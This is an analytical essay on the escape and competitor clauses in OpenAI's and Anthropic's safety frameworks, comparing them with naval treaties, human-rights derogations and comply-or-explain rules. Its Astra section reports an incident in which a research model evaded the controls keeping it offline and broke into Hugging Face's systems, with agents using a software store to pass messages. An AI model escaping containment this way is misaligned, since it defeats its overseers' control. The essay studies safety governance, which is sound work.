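Employees have a large influence on the chance that a hidden change is discovered. Anthropic promises to let staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to impose agreements that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether the safeguards work. These measures should make an executive less confident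 that a change could be kept secret.

An outsider might struggle even to recognise that a safeguard at OpenAI had fallen too low. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the sections on safeguards do not specify what level of assurance the safeguards must provide. F may also be lower, because the company could attribute a weaker filter to its ordinary pre-launch review and reply that it had broken no promise.

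A developer can also avoid the admission by deciding that its model is not dangerous enough to need the safeguard. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's previous policy, though he does not believe the company made any unreasonable calls. That pressure came from fear of having to pause development, which would have harmed Anthropic much more than an embarrassing announcement. But a damaging admission gives a developer the same kind of incentive. Evidence about what a model can do is also often so ambiguous that outsiders could not show that a convenient finding was dishonest.

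In the last row of the table, the reaction to an admission is so weak that the developer uses the clause opportunistically and says so. Repeated announcements could weaken the reaction this much. Karnofsky worried that if Anthropic invoked its old escape clause and nobody reacted, other developers would learn that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Suppose each announcement makes the next one a third less damaging, so that k falls from 50 to about 33 and then to about 22. A developer with 30 to gain would hold back at first and after one announcement, but would go ahead after two. The governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model do not have this problem because their penalty stays the same however often they incur it.

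### Gain and justification

Admitting a change hurts a developer, so developers that would gain little from the change are less likely to make it than those that would gain a lot. In trade, that is roughly the right distinction, because an escape clause is meant for governments under heavy political pressure. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study agreements in which each government knows how much pressure it is under but the others do not. If using the clause hurts the government that uses it, a government under mild pressure won't use it, so the others can infer that a government which does is under heavy pressure.

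A competitor clause, however, is supposed to apply when a safeguard no longer prevents much harm, which has no necessary connection with how much the developer would earn by dropping it. In the example of the eleven groups that want to build a biological weapon, suppose one developer's filter is still the only thing stopping five of them, and relaxing it would earn 70. Another developer's filter stops only one group, and relaxing it would earn 30. If an admission costs 50 and discovery is likely, the first developer announces the change and relaxes its filter while the second keeps its filter in place, even though the first developer's change is more dangerous and harder to defend.

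A developer's gain from lowering its safeguards, g, is partly related to the justification for doing so. A rival's unprotected model may draw customers away from developers with strict filters, which raises g, and it also makes those filters less useful. But g also rises when a developer is short of money or falling behind competitors for reasons unrelated to anyone's safeguards.

The requirement would work better if an unjustified admission hurt the developer more than a justified one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi wants OpenAI to have to name the rival and explain exactly what the rival is doing and why this raises the risk so much that OpenAI feels compelled to respond. Readers could then check the claim, and the rival would have a strong reason to dispute it if it were false. Suppose that, as a result, a justified admission did the developer 15 units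 of harm and an unjustified one did 50. If discovery were likely, a developer that stood to gain 30 units would lower its safeguards only when it had a good case.

thezvi also thinks the clause could deter the rival, provided everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous. A company that is tempted to release a model carelessly would know that OpenAI could follow suit, which would take away some of its advantage, and that OpenAI would be drawing public attention to its irresponsibility. But thezvi warns that the clause is easy to use as an excuse, especially when the rival's model is well behind OpenAI's.

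### Does the clause license what it regulates?

A deeper objection behind Marcus's complaint is that writing the exception down makes it easier to use. A developer that lowers its safeguards without a competitor clause has broken a promise, but one with such a clause can reply that it is doing what it always said it might do. If the clause reduces the admission's harm to the developer from 50 to 15, and discovery is likely, a developer with 30 to gain will lower safeguards it would otherwise have kept.

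Williams and Freund also argue that a company relying on an escape clause has an incentive to claim it is adding little risk even when it is adding a lot. They expect that if Anthropic published a Risk Report calling the risk unacceptably high and deployed the model anyway, the reaction would be milder than if it had deployed the same model in breach of its old promise to pause. If they are right, having permission to proceed lowers k considerably.

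How much the permission lowers k should depend on whether people know about it. Anthropic's old competitor clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that the company still gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding. When Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, one commenter on Karnofsky's post called the switch "a meaningful breaking of a promise", while accepting that the text had always allowed revisions. An exception is a poor defence if few people have read it, so OpenAI's clause would be a better one, because OpenAI described it and its conditions in the public announcement of the framework.

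The usual reply is that developers without an escape clause would not necessarily keep their promises, since they could rewrite the policy or conceal the change. thezvi notes that OpenAI's leadership can revise its framework however it wants. Anthropic's procedure is stricter, since the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even so, Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, after Karnofsky had pressed for the change for about a year. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed its escape clause, but preferred what the post calls "a principled revision". According to Williams and Freund, the new version left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and weakened only its promises about future ones.

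A developer that rewrites its safety rules can loosen them for every future model at once, without having to show that any rival has done anything. A developer that conceals a change accepts no conditions, not even those in OpenAI's clause.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on the payoffs. Suppose a developer would lose 50 by openly breaking a promise, 15 by using a clause, and an expected 20 by concealing the change, since discovery is unlikely. A developer with 30 to gain would lower its safeguards secretly if there were no clause. The clause leads it to disclose the change, which is an improvement. But a developer with only 18 to gain, which would have kept its safeguards without the clause, now lowers them too.

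If discovery is likely, so that concealment carries an expected loss of 60, the clause looks worse. Developers with more than 50 to gain would have broken the promise openly anyway, so the clause reveals no hidden changes. Its main effect is to tempt developers with between 15 and 50 to gain. On these numbers, a written exception is most useful where outsiders can see least of what developers do, which is also where developers can most easily ignore it.

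This comparison may understate the clause's value because it assumes that the developer would have made the same promise without it. Rosendorff and Milner argue that governments sign trade agreements more readily when they know they can escape them, and that many agreements would otherwise have been politically impossible. A developer may likewise promise stronger safeguards if it knows it won't be held to them when a rival acts recklessly.

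## What admission requirements have done in other fields

Governments and companies have worked for decades under rules that let them depart from a standard if they declare the departure. Although none of these rules is quite like an AI developer's, how people behaved under them provides a rough test of the theory of costly escape clauses.

### Battleships

The naval treaties of the 1930s come closest to having a competitor clause, because they let a country exceed its limits in response to what another country had built. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their fleets in London in 1930, but France and Italy would not. The three therefore added Article 21, which newspapers called the "escalator" clause. If one of the three believed that construction by a country outside the limits had materially affected its security, it could exceed its own limits after telling the other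 two how much it would add and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

Britain used the clause in July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons it was allowed. It had a fairly good case, since European countries outside the limits had started or planned more than 70 submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's September 1936 editorial *Competitive Naval Policies*. By that September, the United States had announced, "very reluctantly", that it would do the same. Japan had also announced increases, which the press report *Old Naval Vessels* puts at 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines.

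Japan had a weak case for applying Article 21 to its submarines, since the article let the other parties match an increase only in the same category of ship. In December Japan prepared to invoke the article separately for the submarines. US State Department officials told a Japanese diplomat that they did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its own needs.

One reasonable declaration had led to two more within about seven weeks. The American and Japanese increases stayed within the treaty, but the New Zealand Herald thought they were really about the two countries' rivalry in the Pacific, and remarked that neither government seemed willing to give convincing reasons.

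Britain, France and the United States signed a second agreement in March 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches automatically if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Nobody had to prove anything, because anyone could see whether a country had accepted.

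The tonnage limit was harder to escape. Under Article 25, a signatory could exceed it if a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits and the signatory considered a departure necessary for its security. It had to tell the other signatories exactly what it proposed and why. It then had to consult them to try to keep the departure as small as possible, and wait three months.

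By early 1938 reports were circulating that Japan was building oversized battleships. One member of the British Parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). On 5 February the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo asked Japan what it was building. In its note, Britain warned that it would have to assume Japan was exceeding the limits unless Japan replied with assurances by 20 February (*Text of Notes*, Manawatu Standard, 1938). Japan refused, answering that there was "no logical reasoning" in treating silence as evidence of a breach (quoted in the newspaper report *Naval Building*).

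The three governments had been able to confirm very little. According to the naval-history site NavWeaps, the American attaché in Tokyo had reported in January that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons, and the British, French and German attachés guessed 45,000 tons. But France told the other two governments that it had not been able to establish "with certainty" that Japan had begun any such ship, according to a telegram from the American embassy in London, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*.

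Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, also privately conceded the weakness of the case in a telegram of 8 March 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*. He wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". Hull still wanted to escape the limit, arguing that Japan's refusal to share information itself affected American security, and he did not want a new upper limit to replace it.

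Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March. In their published reasons, they expressed more certainty than Hull had in his telegram. Britain cited the reports and Japan's refusal to deny them, and said it had "no alternative but to regard them as being substantially correct", according to the press summary *Navy Strength*. The American note was similar. France did not invoke the clause, and said it would not unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

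They had guessed right about Japan. It had laid the keel of the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and it laid a sister ship's keel the week the British and American notes appeared. Navypedia, an online reference work on warships, gives the ships' displacement as 63,200 tonnes, nearly 80% over the limit. No foreign navy seems to have known this. In October 1942, ten months into the Pacific war, American naval intelligence still put the ships at 35,000 tons.

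On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. The minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the parties could agree, as Hansard records. Germany, which had its own naval agreement with Britain, signed a similar protocol the same day. Suspicions about Japan had thus allowed Germany to build bigger battleships in Europe. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped that the other European powers would too. The new limit lasted until war broke out in September 1939, when Britain suspended the treaty in a note that the US State Department (1939) passed on. The United States suspended it a month later (Hull, 1939, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

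The American motive was probably mixed. A 2018 article by the historian Matthew Wright for Navy General Board, a naval-history site, says that by late 1937 the US Navy was already considering faster battleships because the ones it had designed within the limit now seemed too slow. Its first sketches came to just over 49,000 tons. Japan's ships were both a real and a convenient reason for a higher limit, and no reader of the American note could have told how much of the increase was a response to them.

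The duty to consult may have achieved more than the duty to give reasons. Hull wanted no ceiling on ship size, but the signatories ended up with one below the sizes in the American sketches. The talks might have produced a similar limit without any treaty obligation, since British dockyards were too small for the largest designs and Britain had its own reason to argue for a lower limit.

OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct is stricter as written than the test Britain and the United States applied in 1938. But the naval powers had to give their reasons three months in advance, to governments that could respond by building more ships. OpenAI does not have to give anyone notice or negotiate the size of the change. Evidence is also hard to get when a rival keeps a dangerous model on its own computers, as it was when Japan kept its ships behind dockyard screens.

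### Human rights in emergencies

Governments use the declared exception in human rights treaties much more often. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets a state suspend some rights, such as freedom of assembly, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, which lawyers call derogation. The state must promptly tell the other parties which rights it is suspending and why, and must notify them again when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain other rights, including freedom from torture. OpenAI's clause does not require a reason or an end date.

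*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011), the main study of who uses the exception, compiles worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. It finds that democracies are the most likely to derogate, even though they tend to violate rights less than other governments do. It argues that governments derogate when they are uncertain of their position at home. Voters, courts and interest groups could punish them for suspending rights, so they use a formal notice to tell these groups that the suspension is temporary and lawful. Dictators with obedient judges have less need to give such notice.

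If this is right, a list of declared departures is a poor guide to who is behaving worst, because it contains the governments that had somebody to answer to. Likewise, AI developers with watchful employees and a reputation for caution would probably declare their departures, while other developers would not.

An admission can protect the party that makes it as well as penalize it. According to *Emergency and Escape*, derogating gives a government "time and legal breathing space", so the notice protects the government that files it. A competitor clause could protect a developer in the same way.

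Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, examined whether the notice limits what governments then do. The study compared violations during notified emergencies with those at other times, including violations of the rights that no emergency can suspend. If the rules worked, abuses of those rights should not have increased. Autocracies committed more of them, while democracies showed no significant change. Countries notify emergencies when something has gone badly wrong, so abuses might have risen even without a notice. Still, the filing requirement evidently did not restrain governments that faced little opposition at home.

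*Pandemic Pass?*, a later study of emergency measures, found that the countries derogating during the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the earlier pattern linking democracy and derogation. Guatemala filed 18 derogations from the Covenant over the pandemic and Peru 17, while Moldova filed two. A government that extends an emergency has to notify again, so a high count may partly reflect diligence. But probably nobody abroad reacted to Guatemala's eighteenth notice as they had to its first.

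### Comply or explain

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets standards for the boards of listed companies, such as having a chair who was independent when appointed. A company must either comply with each provision or publicly explain why it has not. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that writes the Code, mostly leaves shareholders to decide whether the explanation is good enough. This is similar in form to an acknowledgment requirement, since a company that departs from the Code must admit it but is not fined.

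Compliance with the UK's "comply or explain" corporate governance code has been high. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that they increasingly complied. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) quotes figures from the FRC's chairman that 94% of companies in 2014 complied with every provision or with all but one or two. The chairman also credited the approach with allowing more demanding standards than hard rules would. Defenders of escape clauses in trade agreements make the same argument.

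These figures are some evidence, but not proof, that companies dislike having to explain themselves. Many provisions are easy to comply with, and investors might have demanded the same things without a Code. There was also no comparable group of British listed companies that could depart from the Code without explaining why.

The pressure to comply might even be too strong. In *From principles to prosperity*, published by the Institute of Directors, a business group, a former employee of the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that a company that departs from any of the Code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the press, "so why bother?" Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have little time to read each explanation. If they penalise every departure alike, a company with a good reason to depart will comply anyway. An AI developer in that position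 would keep a filter that no longer protected anyone, but this mistake is much less worrying than removing a filter that still worked.

Companies have been much better at complying with the Code than at explaining their departures from it. Arcot and colleagues found that companies often gave standard explanations for departures, and also found problems with monitoring and enforcement. A standard explanation might be that the board considers its arrangements appropriate to the company's circumstances, which any company could say. Nearly two decades later, the FRC was still finding departures with no explanation. In its 2023 review, which FM magazine quotes in *UK FRC*, it also criticized boilerplate explanations and companies that gave only a date by which they would comply.

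The most recent review is more encouraging. The FRC examined 100 companies in November 2025 and found that 25 had departed from at least one provision. More of them now gave specific reasons, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*. Many explained why the arrangement suited them, what protections applied in the meantime and how long the departure would last. The regulator's announcement, FRC (2025), stressed the value of meaningful explanations, and the FRC issued further guidance in March 2026 in *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting*.

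This progress required a regulator that read the explanations and published its criticisms year after year. Nobody has that role under OpenAI's clause. Departures from the Code are also hard to hide, because any shareholder can look up who chairs the company and where that person worked before. A shareholder who objects can vote against the directors, and has a financial motive to do so if the company is badly run. Relaxing a filter on biological questions is much harder to see from outside, and most of the people it endangers own no shares in the developer.

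### Conflicts of interest

Doctors, financial advisers and researchers may often keep a conflict of interest as long as they disclose it. The hope is that disclosure will make them behave better, or at least lead people to give their advice less weight. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this in a laboratory. One participant guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance. Another, who could study the jar closely, gave advice. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers about this incentive.

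Disclosure failed in two ways. Guessers who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose conflict stayed hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the jar holds $18. An adviser with a hidden conflict claims it holds $21, and the guesser believes it. An adviser with a disclosed conflict claims $25, and the guesser takes off $3 and says $22. The guesser who was warned is off by $4, while the one who wasn't is off by $3.

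Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also make the adviser feel morally licensed to exaggerate, since the listener has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their further experiments on both mechanisms.

Later results have been mixed. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the perverse effects in real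 life. They reply that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped discover the original effect, so he is not a neutral judge, but the objection seems fair because bias is seldom that obvious in medicine or in an AI company's estimate of its own marginal risk.

The experiments are relevant to what a developer might do after an announcement. If admissions create moral licence, executives who have announced that they loosened a safeguard may feel freer to loosen it further. A developer that expects sceptical readers might also exaggerate how dangerous the rival's model is.

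The experimental results provide much less evidence about whether the prospect of an announcement would deter a developer from making the first adjustment to its safeguards. The adviser can't avoid disclosure because the experimenter assigned the conflict, whereas a developer can avoid the announcement by leaving its safeguards alone. The adviser also discloses a motive, while the developer would disclose something it has done.

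### When a declaration restrains

Having to declare a departure from a rule seems to restrain conduct best when someone could discover the departure anyway and has the power to respond. Shareholders can see who chairs the board and vote against the directors, and voters and judges in a democracy can often see that the police have banned a march. Where governments faced no such check at home, the duty to notify did little. This fits the previous section's argument that an admission deters only if concealment is also risky, although none of these studies measured that risk directly.

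A duty to give reasons has been a weaker protection than it sounds. British companies gave stock phrases as their reasons for years, and Hull's doubts about the evidence did not appear in the reasons Britain and the United States published. Even a true reason, such as the one about Japan's battleships, did not show how much of the departure it justified.

Of the four cases, only the naval treaties had an exception that depended on a rival's actions. Both times a signatory gave notice that it was departing from the limits, others followed. The notice gave them a lawful occasion to depart, and they used it even when their own reasons were different. This is weak evidence, since it comes from two episodes in a decade when most of the countries involved were rearming anyway. But it suggests that a public announcement could speed up a race to the bottom by letting every other developer know that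 the standard has dropped.

The temptation was also much stronger in some cases than in others. For most British companies, appointing an independent chair is much less trouble than defending a different choice. The naval powers believed their security was at stake, and having to explain themselves delayed them by three months. High compliance with the governance code is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave when losing customers to a less careful rival.

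## What AI developers have said when they changed their safeguards

AI developers' conduct is more direct evidence than the conduct of navies or company boards, but there is less of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their safety frameworks since 2024. They announced the biggest changes and gave reasons for them. Critics found some of the smaller changes by comparing the old text with the new. In its main announcements, neither company mentioned lowering a safeguard under a competitor clause.

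### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

The likeliest occasion for OpenAI to cite a rival's weak safeguards as grounds for weakening its own was the September 2026 launch of Astra, its first model at the Critical threshold. The company had delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards, so it had a commercial reason to want weaker ones. It explained its decisions in four posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), a post on pacing development (18 August), the formal designation of Astra (1 September), and *Safety overview* (3 September, launch day). None of them cites a rival's poorly protected model as a reason to weaken any safeguard.

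However, OpenAI could satisfy its acknowledgment requirement with one sentence in a system card, and it changed Astra's card after the launch. OpenAI (2026) logged edits on 22 and 29 September, including new test results and an appendix about a new product. The four posts therefore make a declared use around Astra unlikely but don't rule one out, and they provide no evidence about OpenAI's other launches.

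Anthropic had a competitor clause from October 2024 until February 2026 and apparently never used it. Karnofsky discussed the alternative of keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use the clause, an option that would have made no sense if the company had already used it.

An unused clause is not evidence that having to announce its use deterred anyone. Anthropic seems to have had no occasion to use one, since it wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen. OpenAI was mostly strengthening the safeguards on Astra, which requires no acknowledgment. Evidence of deterrence would be a case where a developer had a qualifying rival, wanted to loosen a filter, and held back because it would have had to say so, and probably only people inside the company would know of such a case.

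### Changes to the rules in 2025

OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 with a log of the main changes. Within a day Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose) and had left this change out of the log. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote on X, in a post that Goldman and Kahn quoted.

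In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned for a specific kind of misuse, to see how dangerous a model could become in the wrong hands. Its 2025 promise is narrower. OpenAI says it will approximate what an attacker could get out of the model by using a version that hardly ever refuses, but the 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning for the test only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released". A new review can be triggered if OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune a model. However, according to a footnote, models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable.

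Adler was therefore right that OpenAI had narrowed its promise, although the promise still covers some testing of fine-tuned models. In the log's entry on testing methods, OpenAI describes the new text as more detailed and says it will consider a range of techniques, but does not mention that it had removed a specific test. Goldman and Kahn's article includes no reply from OpenAI. Adler was also "overall happy" with the update and noted that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to make it.

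Whether a developer tests fine-tuned versions of a model can determine which safeguards it needs. Suppose a model needs 50 points on a biology test to count as High. It scores 40 as it stands and would score 55 after fine-tuning on laboratory protocols. A developer that tests only the first version can truthfully report that the model is below the threshold. It then doesn't need the safeguards for that threshold, so it has no lowering of those safeguards to acknowledge.

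OpenAI did declare a more conspicuous reduction. It wrote in the log that the framework would no longer cover persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and that it would handle this danger through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn's headline was about persuasion, and three of the seven commentators they quoted by name discussed it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade "a mistake". Their article had one paragraph on the testing change and one critic of it. The change that OpenAI listed therefore attracted more criticism than the one it left out, though this may be partly because persuasion is easier for the public to understand. A developer watching the coverage might conclude that leaving a change out of the log draws less criticism.

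In another log entry, OpenAI wrote that it was removing the levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in its work. Goldman and Kahn described the same change as dropping a ban on releasing anything above medium risk. Both descriptions are defensible. The old limit applied to a model's risk after OpenAI had added its protections, while "High" in the new framework describes what the model can do before protections are added. A model with High capability and good safeguards might therefore have counted as medium under the old rule.

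Developers can also decide that the rules do not apply to a model. That same week OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

OpenAI could even take more risk without changing the framework, according to a textual analysis by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared its coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI. They found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a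 small minority of those dangers and allows the CEO to deploy very dangerous systems. The narrow coverage is partly deliberate, because OpenAI wrote the framework for the most severe harms. The CEO's discretion is the bigger problem for the acknowledgment requirement, because a CEO who may accept the remaining risk has little need to use a clause that requires a public announcement.

Anthropic logged its disputed change, which came a month later. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections against theft that Anthropic required for models past a certain capability threshold. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit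 Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exception covered.

Karnofsky later said that some people had thought the standard was meant to stop even skilled technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had understood it as a lower bar. The amendment may therefore have cleared up real confusion, but it did so in a way that let Anthropic launch on time, and the policy did not require anyone to say how much protection had been lost.

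Neither company cited a competitor as a reason for these changes, so no competitor clause was involved. Anyone with both versions of a policy can compare them, and critics did so within days. They would find it much harder to spot a weaker filter if the policy's text stayed the same.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back its models, alone if necessary, until it had reduced their absolute risk to an acceptable level. This is the clearest case so far of a developer saying publicly that it will accept weaker safeguards than it promised because other developers will not match the stronger ones. Because Anthropic replaced the rule, the conditions in its old competitor clause did not apply.

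Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the protections it would need for its next thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic had never fully defined those protections and could have set them low enough to meet easily, but it said doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

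Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic describes. The company's models pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong public case.

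Anthropic changed its promise before reaching the thresholds in question, because it expected that the rest of the industry would not stop. It referred to competitors only in general terms and did not identify a rival that had released a dangerous model without protections. OpenAI's clause would not have covered such a change, since OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has actually developed or released something dangerous.

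Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that security against state-backed hackers was not achievable in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years. The timing could mean that Anthropic warned everyone early that it could not keep a promise, that it dropped the promise once keeping it began to look burdensome, or both. The early warning still had some value because governments and customers had time to respond before any model crossed those thresholds.

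Part of Karnofsky's defence is that if Anthropic paused alone without being able to prove that its models were dangerous, others would probably treat the pause as a false alarm and carry on. He also thinks that rigid promises can misdirect effort. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave its network, and he worries that the company neglected more ordinary security as a result. He does not think that catastrophic risk from the AI systems of early 2026 was high, or that any voluntary policy could keep risk low in the long run.

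The risk of false alarms is a good reason not to rely on a pause to alert the world, but a weaker reason to remove the promise, because a precautionary rule is most useful when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Under its earlier practice, it would have applied the full safeguards as a precaution, as it did for biological weapons in 2025. At the higher thresholds, it now promises to carry out its own plans and explain what risk remains. If the model has crossed the threshold, the public gets that explanation instead of the full safeguards.

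Williams and Freund worry that the public will judge Anthropic more leniently under the new policy. There is also a risk that other developers will copy the retreat. Anthropic takes some credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and its exceptions might spread the same way. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's 2025 framework. In a footnote, OpenAI says that two of its internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. That update, from October 2024, also extended Anthropic's competitor clause to ordinary rivals. OpenAI introduced its own clause six months later, with stricter conditions, and does not say where the idea came from.

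Anthropic now relies more on publicity to restrain itself. Alongside the Risk Reports, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to find ways of testing its systems for weaknesses that outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Another is to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public, so if it misses a goal, it has to give itself a poor grade. That partly acknowledges the failure, but Anthropic can then set easier goals.

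The ambiguity that led Anthropic to change its policy also weakens its promise to acknowledge absolute risk. The promise applies only if Anthropic believes the risk is significant, and it may never form that belief if it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. The February announcement does not describe the absolute risk from Anthropic's existing models as high, and it does not use marginal risk to justify keeping them on sale. By that account, Anthropic did not yet have to publish the detailed comparison with competitors or get special approval from its board and trust. If the duty to acknowledge risk had begun when the company could no longer show that the risk was low, it would already have applied to biological weapons.

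### Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a different kind of test, because the company was tightening its safeguards. It began with a breach by another model. In July 2026 an unreleased research model got around the controls that were meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the AI agents used an internal software store as a message board and as a route to the internet. OpenAI published its findings in August, and METR and Redwood Research published investigations of their own. The main events of 2026 were these:

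| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Began treating the research model's activity as a security incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest run still on hold, and said it would change the framework |
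| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Halted training and testing of its most capable models after another breach |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safeguards from training to release |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical level. It had expected to update the framework first but did not. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it may have been right to postpone it and spend August on security work, but none of the four posts mentions that it had expected to do the update first. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but leaves those for Critical models to be specified, so OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it was deciding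 whether Astra met the requirement.

The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which need not yet be in place. OpenAI listed stricter security controls on 7 August, paused the activities that did not yet meet them, and let others continue. It designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in the same post that declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. On a generous view, the company treated Astra as Critical for weeks before it was sure. A sceptic would add that a developer which chooses the date of the designation can wait until the duty to halt would have no effect.

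Press reports and OpenAI's own posts emphasize different reasons for its slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety, and that it told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's post of 1 September, however, says that the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to harden its training systems. There were probably several reasons, and the company had no motive to hide them, but an outsider can't tell how much of the delay was due to the framework. It would be even harder to tell how much of a decision to weaken safeguards was due to a rival.

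OpenAI cited competitors as a reason for more caution. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt an urgency to prepare for the same capabilities appearing elsewhere, Axios reported. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. The delays were expensive, but a company that announces stronger protections gains a reputation for care. The Astra announcements are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would be as open when loosening a safeguard.

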